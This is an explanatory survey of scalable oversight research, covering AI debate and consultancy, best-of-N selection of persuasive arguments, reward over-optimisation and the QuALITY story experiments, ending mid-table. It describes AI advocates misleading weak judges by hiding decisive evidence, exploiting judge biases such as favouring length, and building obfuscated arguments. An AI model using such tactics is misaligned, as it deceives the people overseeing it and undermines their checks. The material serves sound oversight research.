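# Making AI advocates more persuasive at inference time as a stand-in for more capable advocates

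## Why oversight experiments make their advocates more persuasive

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors could not do themselves and cannot fully check. In several proposed solutions, AI systems act as advocates that argue for answers, and a person or a weaker model judges the arguments. Testing such a proposal requires advocates much more capable than the judge, and ideally more capable than any existing model. Since models that capable are not available, many researchers make an existing model more persuasive at inference time, meaning while it runs and without further training. Commonly, the model writes a batch of arguments and the researchers keep the one that a scoring model rates most convincing. How much researchers can learn about future systems from these experiments depends on whether the strengthened advocate behaves like a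 more capable model or is only more persuasive.

AI output is already hard to check in ordinary use. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, from long derivations to audits of schedules. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading such an argument is not enough to tell the user whether to accept it. The same difficulty affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

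### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, each rewarded for winning. The idea rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a judge can decide questions that would be too hard to answer alone, because each advocate has an incentive to expose the other's errors. They compare the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals play one game. The amateur could not evaluate the individual moves, but can count the score and make a fair guess at who is better.

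Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison condition. A single advocate, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters assign and that is right exactly half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides whether to accept the answer. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one system that may be arguing for something false.

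*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a science-fiction story that the judge has not read. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both candidate answers say she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes hiking with him. In one, they look for uranium, find none and eat their lunch. In the other, he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The debater for the isotopes answer accurately quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. The opposing debater then quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is, which places the lesson at dinner, after the hike. The human judge correctly chose the uranium answer, with 85% confidence.

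If this were a consultancy, the judge would hear only the advocate for isotopes half the time, with its genuine quotation. The dinner would come up only if the judge thought to ask where the conversation took place, and even then the consultant would have no reason to help. In one consultancy from the same experiments, the question was why nobody in a town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. He was a visitor from another star, and the story has a line about his people touring "every habitable star system". The consultant was assigned the answer that he was using a false name, and never quoted that line. The judge raised the possibility of an interstellar visitor but made no progress with it, and leaned towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

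Some researchers think consultancy is too hostile to be a fair comparison. As Michael and colleagues concede, a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, so forcing it to argue for falsehoods on half the questions exaggerates the danger. One response is open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tests ways of helping people supervise AI, uses this version. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) compared debate with consultancy using both assigned and chosen answers. Debate beat consultancy across all their tasks when they assigned the answers at random. When they let the advocates choose, judges were still convinced of wrong answers less often in debate.

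### Two kinds of head start

Khan and colleagues distinguish experiments by the advantage the advocates have over the judge. Under information asymmetry, the advocates can read material that the judge cannot, such as the story about Teena, though the judge may be the same model. Under capability asymmetry, the advocates and the judge have the same material, but the advocates are better reasoners.

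Hiding the story from the judge is useful because it forces the judge to rely on the advocates. A judge that sees the whole problem can ignore them and answer from its own knowledge. But hidden text imitates only one way a future system might surpass its supervisors, which Khan and colleagues list as a limitation. Hiding the text also affects the results. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct question-answering, where the judge answers alone, on reading tasks with hidden text, but results were mixed on tasks without it.

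In both designs the experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, so they can grade the judge's verdicts. Researchers call this sandwiching. The judge is less capable than both the AI system and the experts who wrote the answer key. The reasoning, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, that is some evidence that the same protocol would lift experts beyond expert level.

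### Why one strength is not enough

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy twice, once with human advocates and once with GPT-4. With human advocates, many of them from the New York University debate team, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4, there was no difference between the two. An experimenter who had run only the GPT-4 version would have concluded that debate has no advantage over consultancy, which was true for GPT-4 in 2023 but may not be true for later models.

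Their analysis of the judges' mistakes suggests why advocates' strength matters so much. In the human debates, 46% of errors came from a mistake by the honest debater, such as missing a piece of evidence, and better debaters should make fewer of those. In the human consultancies, 52% of errors came from consultants obscuring relevant evidence, which better consultants should do more often. Accuracy should therefore rise in debate and fall in consultancy as advocates improve. The evidence for this is thin, since people and GPT-4 differ in more than strength and the team did not collect data for all four conditions over the same months. Testing the prediction requires measuring accuracy at more than one level of advocate strength.

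The theory has the same gap. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE through debate. This class includes perfect play in long board games and is thought to go far beyond what such a judge could verify from a single advocate. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so it doesn't establish what happens with mediocre debaters or whether progress from mediocre to excellent is smooth.

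Oversight may become less reliable as the overseen system grows more capable. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the debater on the wrong side builds an argument too long and tangled for the honest debater to rebut briefly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists it as a known weakness of some debate protocols. A more skilled dishonest debater might well be better at this. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier work on four oversight games found that success rates declined in all four as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best of the four at a fixed skill gap between overseer and system.

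Even large, recent experiments can leave open how an advocate's skill affects a judge's accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from language models on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. Among the model judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 (from 84.9% to 90.4%), but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse (from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that falls short of conventional statistical significance). The study varied the judge widely but always used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate, so it cannot show whether a better advocate would have raised or lowered the human judges' accuracy.

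So experimenters need a set of advocates that range in persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues built twenty, using four base models and varying how many arguments each advocate sampled and whether it revised them after criticism.

### Measuring persuasiveness

Experiments usually rank advocates by how often the judge sides with them. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer that debater defends. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they run each match twice with the answers swapped and average the results. If debater 1's average win rate against debater 2 is above one half, debater 1 is more persuasive.

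Win rates between pairs do not give an overall ranking when there are twenty debaters who have not all met. Khan and colleagues therefore fit Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each debater gets a single number, and the predicted win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

where E1 and E2 are their ratings. The fitting procedure looks for the set of ratings whose predictions come closest to the win rates observed. Only differences count, so someone has to choose a zero point, and Khan and colleagues chose Claude 2.1 with a single sampled argument. On that scale GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of sixteen arguments, rated 141. The exponent is then (0 − 141)/400, or about −0.35, ten to that power is about 0.44, and 1/1.44 comes to roughly 0.69. A lead of 141 points means winning about 69% of the time.

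The experimenter can do this calculation without knowing the right answers, using only questions, pairs of candidate answers and a judge's picks. Its main attraction is that researchers who one day oversee systems beyond human expertise could still raise an advocate's win rate, even though they will have no answer key. Khan and colleagues recommend tuning debaters for Elo even when an answer key exists, because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when assigned the wrong answer. A debater that always conceded when assigned the wrong answer would produce 100% judge accuracy in the experiment, but the protocol would be useless wherever neither the judge nor the model knew which answer was wrong.

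Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and unlike win rate, it requires the answer key to compute. For debate, Khan and colleagues measure it in matches between two copies of the same model. Once the copies have swapped sides, each has a win rate of one half by construction, whatever the judge's accuracy.

In consultancy, the consultant's win rate can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. Let c be the share of cases in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and w the share when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned right and wrong answers equally often, its win rate is (c + w)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. Suppose a consultant improves from c = 0.8 and w = 0.4 to c = 0.9 and w = 0.7. Its win rate rises from 60% to 80%, and the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. A consultant that always won would leave the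 judge at 50% accuracy.

A third measure matters when the purpose is training. Irving and colleagues point out that, once training is over, one can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer. It then matters whether that answer is right. Arcadia Alignment, a research team working on debate as a training method, calls this proposer accuracy in its study *debate with self play best of n optimization*. The proposer is the advocate that puts forward its own answer. If a proposer writes and selects 100 programs, of which 60 work, and the judge approves those 60 and 30 of the broken ones, the proposer's win rate is 90%, the judge's accuracy is 70% and the proposer's accuracy is 60%. Arcadia Alignment says it is concerned that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

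### Skill and polish

An advocate that has gained 141 points may have done so by finding better evidence, reasoning more carefully or catching more of its opponent's errors. These are substantive skills, which depend on understanding the question. It may instead have learned to write in a way that one particular judge likes. This is rhetorical polish, and it would work as well on any other question.

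In experiments by Khan and colleagues, stronger debaters used more quotations that a program had checked word for word against the story. But the model judges also preferred longer arguments, even worse ones, and debaters told to write more words earned higher ratings. Early on, the team could not tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or only lengthened them, so they eventually imposed strict word limits. Win rate and Elo cannot show whether the arguments improved, because both depend entirely on the judge's decision, which may reflect the judge's prior beliefs as much as the argument. For this reason, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) adds a separate evaluation by a language model.

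A more capable model would certainly bring more substantive skill, and probably more polish as well. Carro and colleagues use the term judge hacking for exploiting a judge's biases, and there is no reason to expect stronger models to be worse at it. Skill and polish differ in how well they work once the judge learns. Both sides can write at length, so a judge trained on many debates along with the correct answers should stop rewarding padding, and the advocate's gain from it would then disappear. A decisive quotation tends to go with the right answer, so the same judge should keep rewarding it. If an advocate's advantage survives this training, it was probably substantive.

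This is a good test, but it has some limitations. Training the judge requires questions with known answers, and what it learns from them may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Advocates that keep optimising may also find new weaknesses in the judge as fast as training removes them.

It is harder to say whether concealment reflects an advocate's capability. The consultant in the Haron Gorka case won by leaving a line out, and doing that well takes an understanding of the story. This is a substantive skill, even when used to defend a wrong answer, and a future model would be better at it. Training can make a judge warier of consultants, but, as Khan and colleagues note, a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot easily tell an honest consultant, who has none to show, from a dishonest one who is hiding it. A rise in persuasiveness that lowers judge accuracy may therefore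 faithfully imitate a more capable advocate.

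## How choosing the best of N arguments changes an advocate

Best-of-N sampling strengthens an advocate without changing the underlying model. The advocate reads the question, the answer it has to defend and the transcript so far, then separately writes N complete arguments. The arguments differ because language models choose each word partly at random. One may open with a quotation while another mostly addresses the opponent's last claim. A preference model scores each argument, usually by estimating how likely the judge is to side with it. The advocate submits the highest-scoring one, and the judge never sees the others.

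Any model that can score arguments can be used to choose among them. In RLHF, the scorer is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which output a person would prefer. Khan and colleagues used log probabilities from GPT-4-Turbo as scores. Scoring does not require the right answer, so the method works for an advocate on either side.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists among the advantages of best-of-N sampling that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also lets oversight researchers vary how persuasive an advocate is. If the preference model predicts the judge's preferences reasonably well, setting N to 1, 4 and 16 turns one model into three increasingly persuasive advocates, where N = 1 is the unmodified model.

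### How hard N pushes

Researchers usually measure selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected outputs from the model's ordinary ones. To calculate it, they divide each selected output's probability under best-of-N by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that best-of-N returns. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

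For best-of-N the calculation is short. Rank every argument the model could write by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of N samples lands below rank u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so an argument at rank u becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 16, the very best arguments become 16 times as likely and a median argument about 2,000 times less likely. Only arguments in the top 17% gain at all. The logarithm of N × u^(N−1) is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N over the selected arguments. The divergence is therefore

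log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 2.50 for N = 32. Each doubling of N doubles the cost and adds less than 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. Best-of-N returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so that output never becomes more than twice as likely. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples rarely repeat, and too high when repeats are common. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap between the formula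 and the actual divergence at N of about 20.

A model almost never writes the same 150-word argument twice, so the formula should be close for advocates. But the formula treats two paraphrases of one argument as different outputs. An advocate with only two arguments on a question resembles the two-output model, however many ways it words them, and further samples add little after the first four or five.

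Beirami and colleagues also bound how often a best-of-N output can beat an ordinary one when the scorer picks the winner. Suppose one side gets N samples and the other gets one. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the side with N wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time. For N = 16 that is 94%, which would be a lead of about 480 Elo points. Gains in practice are much smaller. In the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, sixteen samples and a better base model together gave GPT-4-Turbo a lead of only 141 points over Claude 2.1. The bound compares two outputs written for the same prompt, but the two sides in a debate defend different answers, and the answer often matters more to the judge than the wording.

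### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards high-scoring outputs, and developers often cap how far the model may diverge from the original. The ideal solution under any such cap is known, and it multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. If best-of-N came close to that solution, an experimenter could use sampling to preview what training would do.

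When scores follow a bell curve, choosing the best of N arguments raises the average score almost as much as any method could at the same divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that under a divergence limit of K nats, no method can raise the average of such scores by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For N = 16, K is 1.84, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. The best of 16 draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, more than nine-tenths of the limit.

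Other cases are less favourable. In an example with three possible outputs from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-N stays clearly short of the ideal until N reaches about 50. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that for a single-step output, best-of-N matches the ideal exactly only if the scores have one particular exponential distribution. They also prove that the difference per token (a word fragment) shrinks to zero for long outputs, but this requires N to grow exponentially with output length. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument, or roughly 200 tokens. At that length, matching a trained model that had drifted by 0.1 nats per token would require an N of e^20, about 485 million.

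The proof also assumes that a text's score is the sum of scores for its neighbouring pieces. This suits a penalty for repetition but not persuasiveness, since one misquotation can discredit everything around it.

Actual training can also differ a good deal from the ideal solution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to get the same effect. A model can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the score they reached. They conclude that divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. The figure of 1.84 nats is therefore useful for comparing an advocate at N = 16 with the same advocate at N = 4, but much less useful for comparing either with an advocate trained to win.

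### When a higher score stops helping

A preference model only approximates the judge, so selecting strongly for a high score can make the outputs worse. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this over-optimisation carefully. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained much smaller proxy models on most of those labels. Then they selected outputs by the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

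At first the gold score rose, and then it fell while the proxy's score was still going up. For best-of-N, the average gold score followed the curve

R = d (α − β d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on this form using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment at N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where the curve still fitted. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores and lost less at high pressure.

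In a side experiment directly relevant to advocates, they repeated the selection with a base model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical to the smaller model's. So the stronger writer did not exploit the scorer any faster. However, they tried only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

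For the gold score to fall, the scorer has to go wrong on unusual outputs in particular. Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, each point gained on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of gold score, so selection becomes less efficient but still helps. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has correctly learned that longer answers tend to be better among ordinary ones, but keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness of best-of-N to the same problem, that a scorer can be accurate on the model's typical outputs but inaccurate on those that selection typically returns.

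Removing one such feature may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of over-optimisation in training methods that have no separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not solve the problem, and may have made it worse. The word limits that Khan and colleagues imposed prevent padding but do not restrict other features of style.

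Aouad and colleagues repeated the measurement on a larger scale in 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This held for both best-of-N and a simulated form of reinforcement learning, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. The growth is very slow, since the square root of log M increases by only about 40% over their 500-fold range of dataset sizes. Their theory caps the gain at the lower of two limits, one set by the divergence and one by the data. Since the divergence of best-of-N grows roughly as log N, experimenters can usefully raise N about in proportion to the number of comparisons they have collected. A preference model that merely follows a prompt has no M, but its knowledge of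 the judge presumably sets a similar limit.

An experimenter could increase N until the results stop improving. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a condition under which this is safe. If the true quality of outputs first rises and then falls as their proxy score increases, the value of best-of-N has a single peak, so once one more sample stops helping, no further sample will help. But this holds only for a single curve, and when easy questions peak early and hard ones late, the average over both can have several turning points. The experimenter could also select less sharply by using soft best-of-N, which draws the final output at random from the N candidates, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the scorer is poor.

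Over-optimisation can arise in two ways in an oversight experiment. First, the preference model may predict the judge's decisions poorly. Extra samples then eventually stop raising the advocate's win rate, which the experimenter can see without an answer key. Second, the judge's approval may be a poor guide to the truth. The win rate then keeps rising while accuracy falls, and the experimenter needs an answer key to notice. Gao and colleagues name the equivalent gap in their own setting, between what raters approve and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their study, and their curves do not measure it.

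### When both sides select

RLHF has a single model optimising against the scorer, but a debate has two advocates, so the effect on the judge's accuracy depends on how much each of them gains. The toy example below illustrates this. It simplifies by treating the preference model as a perfect copy of the judge and by putting mean scores through a logistic curve instead of averaging over every possible pair of arguments.

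Each argument's score is the judge's log-odds of accepting the answer it supports, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of accepting that answer to the probability of rejecting it. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of acceptance, and a score of 1.5 to about 82%. Suppose that scores for arguments supporting the right answer have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and that scores for arguments supporting the wrong answer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. In a debate, the judge's log-odds for the right answer are the right side's score minus the wrong side's. In a consultancy, only one side argues, so the judge's log-odds depend on that side's score alone.

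When each advocate submits a single sample, debate accuracy is about 82%. Consultancy accuracy is about 66%, because the judge accepts 82% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. If every advocate instead submits the best of 16 samples, each side's mean score rises by 1.77 times its spread, from 1.5 to 2.91 for the right side and from 0 to 1.06 for the wrong side. The gap widens from 1.5 to 1.85, and debate accuracy rises to 86%.

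Consultancy accuracy falls to 60%, even though consultants gain more points when arguing for the right answer. The judge already accepted most right answers, so the extra 1.41 points raise acceptance only from 82% to 95%. For wrong answers, the smaller gain raises acceptance from 50% to 74%. The consultant's win rate, averaged over right and wrong assignments, rises from 66% to 85%.

If the spreads are 0.5 for the right side and 1.0 for the wrong side, with the same means, both protocols get worse:

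| Samples per advocate | Debate, spreads 0.8 and 0.6 | Consultancy, spreads 0.8 and 0.6 | Debate, spreads 0.5 and 1.0 | Consultancy, spreads 0.5 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 66% | 82% | 66% |
| 4 | 85% | 63% | 73% | 57% |
| 16 | 86% | 60% | 65% | 53% |
| 32 | 87% | 59% | 61% | 52% |

An experimenter who tested only single-sample advocates could not tell the two cases apart. The effect of selection depends on which side has more room to improve. In a debate, that is the side whose arguments vary more in persuasiveness, because selection improves each side by the same multiple of its spread. In a consultancy, a side also has less room if it is already close to always convincing the judge, which usually favours the wrong answer. Selection could still raise consultancy accuracy in principle, for example from 66% to 68% if the wrong side's spread were 0.2 and the right side's 0.8.

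Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie concerns the gap between the two advocates' mean persuasiveness, and either advocate could have the larger spread. An advocate for the right answer who finds the decisive passage in some drafts and misses it in others has a large spread, so it can gain a lot from more drafts. But an advocate for a wrong answer who can try any number of misleading readings might have a larger spread.

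Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove a related result for a different set-up. A single model writes N answers to a problem, some right and some wrong, and a reward model picks one. When the scores of both groups follow bell curves and the wrong answers have the larger spread, the wrong answers win at large N even if their mean is lower. The turnover comes at about

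N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and spread of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w those of the wrong answers'. With the second set of numbers in the toy example, N* is about 90. This is a rough guide, as Yano and colleagues say themselves. The formula assumes that the best of N lies √(2 log N) spreads above the mean, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives as an upper limit on the true average. At N = 16 the limit is 2.35 and the true average 1.77. In the toy debate the wrong side would not draw level until N was above 400.

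In Yano and colleagues' set-up, accuracy can rise before it falls, because at small N choosing by score mostly means choosing right answers over wrong ones. In the toy debate, accuracy moves in only one direction from the second sample on, because each advocate cannot change its answer. An advocate that picks its own answer, as in open consultancy, is closer to Yano and colleagues' set-up, so its proposer accuracy could improve at N = 4 and collapse at N = 1,000. Yano and colleagues propose to detect this danger without an answer key by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the group with the higher mean is correct. That assumption fails on questions where the wrong answer is more convincing, which are the questions for which people want oversight.

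### Tactics too rare to sample

These effects apply to arguments that the model already writes fairly often, because best-of-N cannot make any argument more than N times as likely as it was. Suppose an advocate uses a certain tactic in one argument out of 1,000. The chance that it appears among 16 samples is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, and the preference model must still recognise it as the best. In the other 98.4% of cases, the judge effectively faces an advocate that doesn't know the tactic. The advocate would need 693 samples for an even chance of producing it at least once. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the best output has a probability of one in 10,000, and selection finds it only when N reaches about 10,000.

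This applies to honest tactics as well as dishonest ones. In the debate about Teena, the judge found the right answer because one debater quoted her mother's question at dinner. If the model quoted that passage in only one of every 1,000 drafts, it would almost never appear among the 16 drafts that best-of-16 chooses from. A more capable model might quote it in every draft.

Repeated training has no such limit, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. Suppose developers repeatedly train the advocate to imitate its own best-of-16 arguments, sampling from the newest model each time. If the imitation is perfect and the preference model always picks the rare tactic when it appears, the advocate uses the tactic 1.6% of the time after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. Three rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096, but no round needs more than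 16 samples per question. Meta trained its Llama 2 models further on best-of-N outputs in much this way, sampling from the newest model at each stage. Reinforcement learning also compounds. Gao and colleagues observe that best-of-N searches close to the original model, with divergence growing as log N. Each step of reinforcement learning instead starts from the result of the previous step, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

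A judge who holds up against best-of-16 advocates has therefore held up against the tactics that the current model uses fairly often. A trained advocate may rely on other tactics, which is a reason to test judges against debaters trained to win, as some researchers have done. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their own curves may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which the models they studied were too weak to do.

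## The QuALITY experiment: better debate verdicts, worse consultancy verdicts

Selection can help or mislead a judge depending on which side gains more from it, and only an experiment can show which does. Khan and colleagues tested this with language models arguing about short stories, and found that more persuasive advocates made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Several later experiments borrowed their design or tested how far the result extends.

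### The task and the rules

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used only its science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s and typically about 7,000 tokens long. They chose questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly, but fewer than half of readers limited to 45 seconds did. From each question's four answers, they kept the right one and the wrong one that readers had picked as the best distractor. A plausible wrong answer matters because models tend to concede when defending an obviously false one.

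A debate lasts three rounds. In each round both debaters write at the same time, having read the story and the earlier rounds. Both get the same instructions, which advise them to set out their case in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Neither is told which answer is right. A consultancy also lasts three rounds, with a judge model asking questions between them. Debaters may write 150 words per argument and consultants 300, so the advocates get 900 words in total under either protocol. If debate allowed more words, it might do better simply because the judge had more to read.

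The judge has not read the story, so a program checks the quotations. It ignores punctuation and capital letters, looks for the quoted words in the story and marks each quotation as verified or unverified. At first, model judges believed unverified quotations just as readily as verified ones, and the marks influenced their verdicts only after Khan and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions. Model judges also tended to favour answers in a particular position, so each judge read every transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

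### Scoring drafts against a placeholder

In a debate, the judge's verdict on a draft depends on what the opponent writes. Since both debaters write at once, the opponent's argument for the current round does not exist yet. Khan and colleagues therefore added each draft to the transcript, followed by a one-line placeholder for the opponent's argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

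GPT-4-Turbo then read this transcript without the story and had to reply with one letter, A or B. The draft's score was the log-probability that the model assigned to the letter of the side the draft argued for. The quotation checker ran before the scoring, so GPT-4-Turbo could see which quotations were genuine.

One published pair of drafts shows how this works. Both argue that a narrator called Corrigan does not see Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet, as a hero. The first quotes Corrigan suspecting a swindle and sending Gorb away. It scored −0.00015, a probability of 99.98%. The second includes Corrigan's admission that he appreciates Gorb's cleverness, which slightly undermines the case. It scored −0.048, or about 95.4%.

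Both probabilities are very high because a bare assertion is easy to argue against. Selection uses only the ranking of the drafts, so this does no harm if the drafts that do best against the placeholder would also do best against a real argument. But the scorer doesn't reward a draft for anticipating what the opponent is about to write, so an advocate could end up with an argument that looks strong alone but fails when the other side quotes the next paragraph of the story. In the second and third rounds, the transcript contains the opponent's real earlier arguments, so the scorer can reward good replies to those.

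### The tournament and the self-play test

Sampling and revision turned four base models into twenty debaters: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Playing every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. This took forty matches, in four rounds of ten. Each match covered 291 questions. The debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

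Besides each debater's overall Elo rating, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to fit two further ratings from the eighty win rates, one for when the debater defended the right answer (E_C) and one for when it defended the wrong answer (E_I). If debater 1 has the right answer and debater 2 has the wrong one, the predicted probability that the judge picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I of debater 2 − E_C of debater 1)/400))

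The difference between a debater's own two ratings, E_C − E_I, is the advantage that it gets from holding the right answer.

Khan and colleagues then measured judge accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Since both sides were equally skilled, the judge could do better than chance only if the right answer was easier to defend.

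When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides have the same rating, so the accuracy the formula predicts depends only on the advantage of holding the right answer. An advantage of zero gives 50%, and 100 points give 64%. The 76% that judges reached with the best debaters corresponds to about 200 points. GPT-4-Turbo's advantage from holding the right answer was therefore larger than its best-of-16 version's 141-point lead over single-sample Claude 2.1.

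### Accuracy in debate and consultancy

With GPT-4-Turbo advocates that chose the best of sixteen drafts, model judges reached 76% accuracy in debate and 54% in consultancy. Judges with no help reached 48%, about the same as guessing, which suggests they did not already know the stories. A judge that could read the story reached 92.5%. Debate therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between judges with no help and the judge that could read the story, and consultancy closed about 13%.

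These headline figures come from only 47 questions, the set that Khan and colleagues also gave to human judges. With so few questions, the standard error on an accuracy of 76% is about six points. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and every judge model they tried was still more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help.

Consultancy accuracy also barely improved with a better judge, while debate accuracy clearly improved. Similarly, taking a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised debate accuracy by about four points but lowered consultancy accuracy by up to half a point. Voting removes errors that vary from one reading to the next, but the judge is likely to make the same mistake every time if a consultant has left out the decisive passage.

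### Two opposite slopes

As debaters' Elo ratings rose, their advantage from holding the right answer grew and judges became more accurate in the self-play test. Khan and colleagues call the correlation between rating and accuracy strong and plot a fitted line, but they do not state its slope in the text. The two results are not independent, because self-play accuracy depends on the advantage. The self-play test mainly adds evidence that the pattern holds on questions outside the tournament.

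Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament transcripts, and accuracy rose with debater rating for all three judges. Stronger judges distinguished more sharply between the debaters. In one match, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater choosing from eight drafts faced a GPT-4-Turbo debater choosing from 32. The weaker debater won 30% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 18% with GPT-4-Turbo.

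In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as N increased. Consultants won more often, and accuracy fell because those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues again show the trend on charts without stating a slope in the text.

A small rerun suggests how large the fall might be. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and one draft per argument. The judge was right on 39 questions when the consultant defended the right answer and on 13 when it defended the wrong one. Fleming's table gives the average as 57.5%, but 52 correct verdicts out of 80 is 65%.

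| Judge's situation | Khan and colleagues, best of 16 | Fleming, single draft |
|---|---|---|
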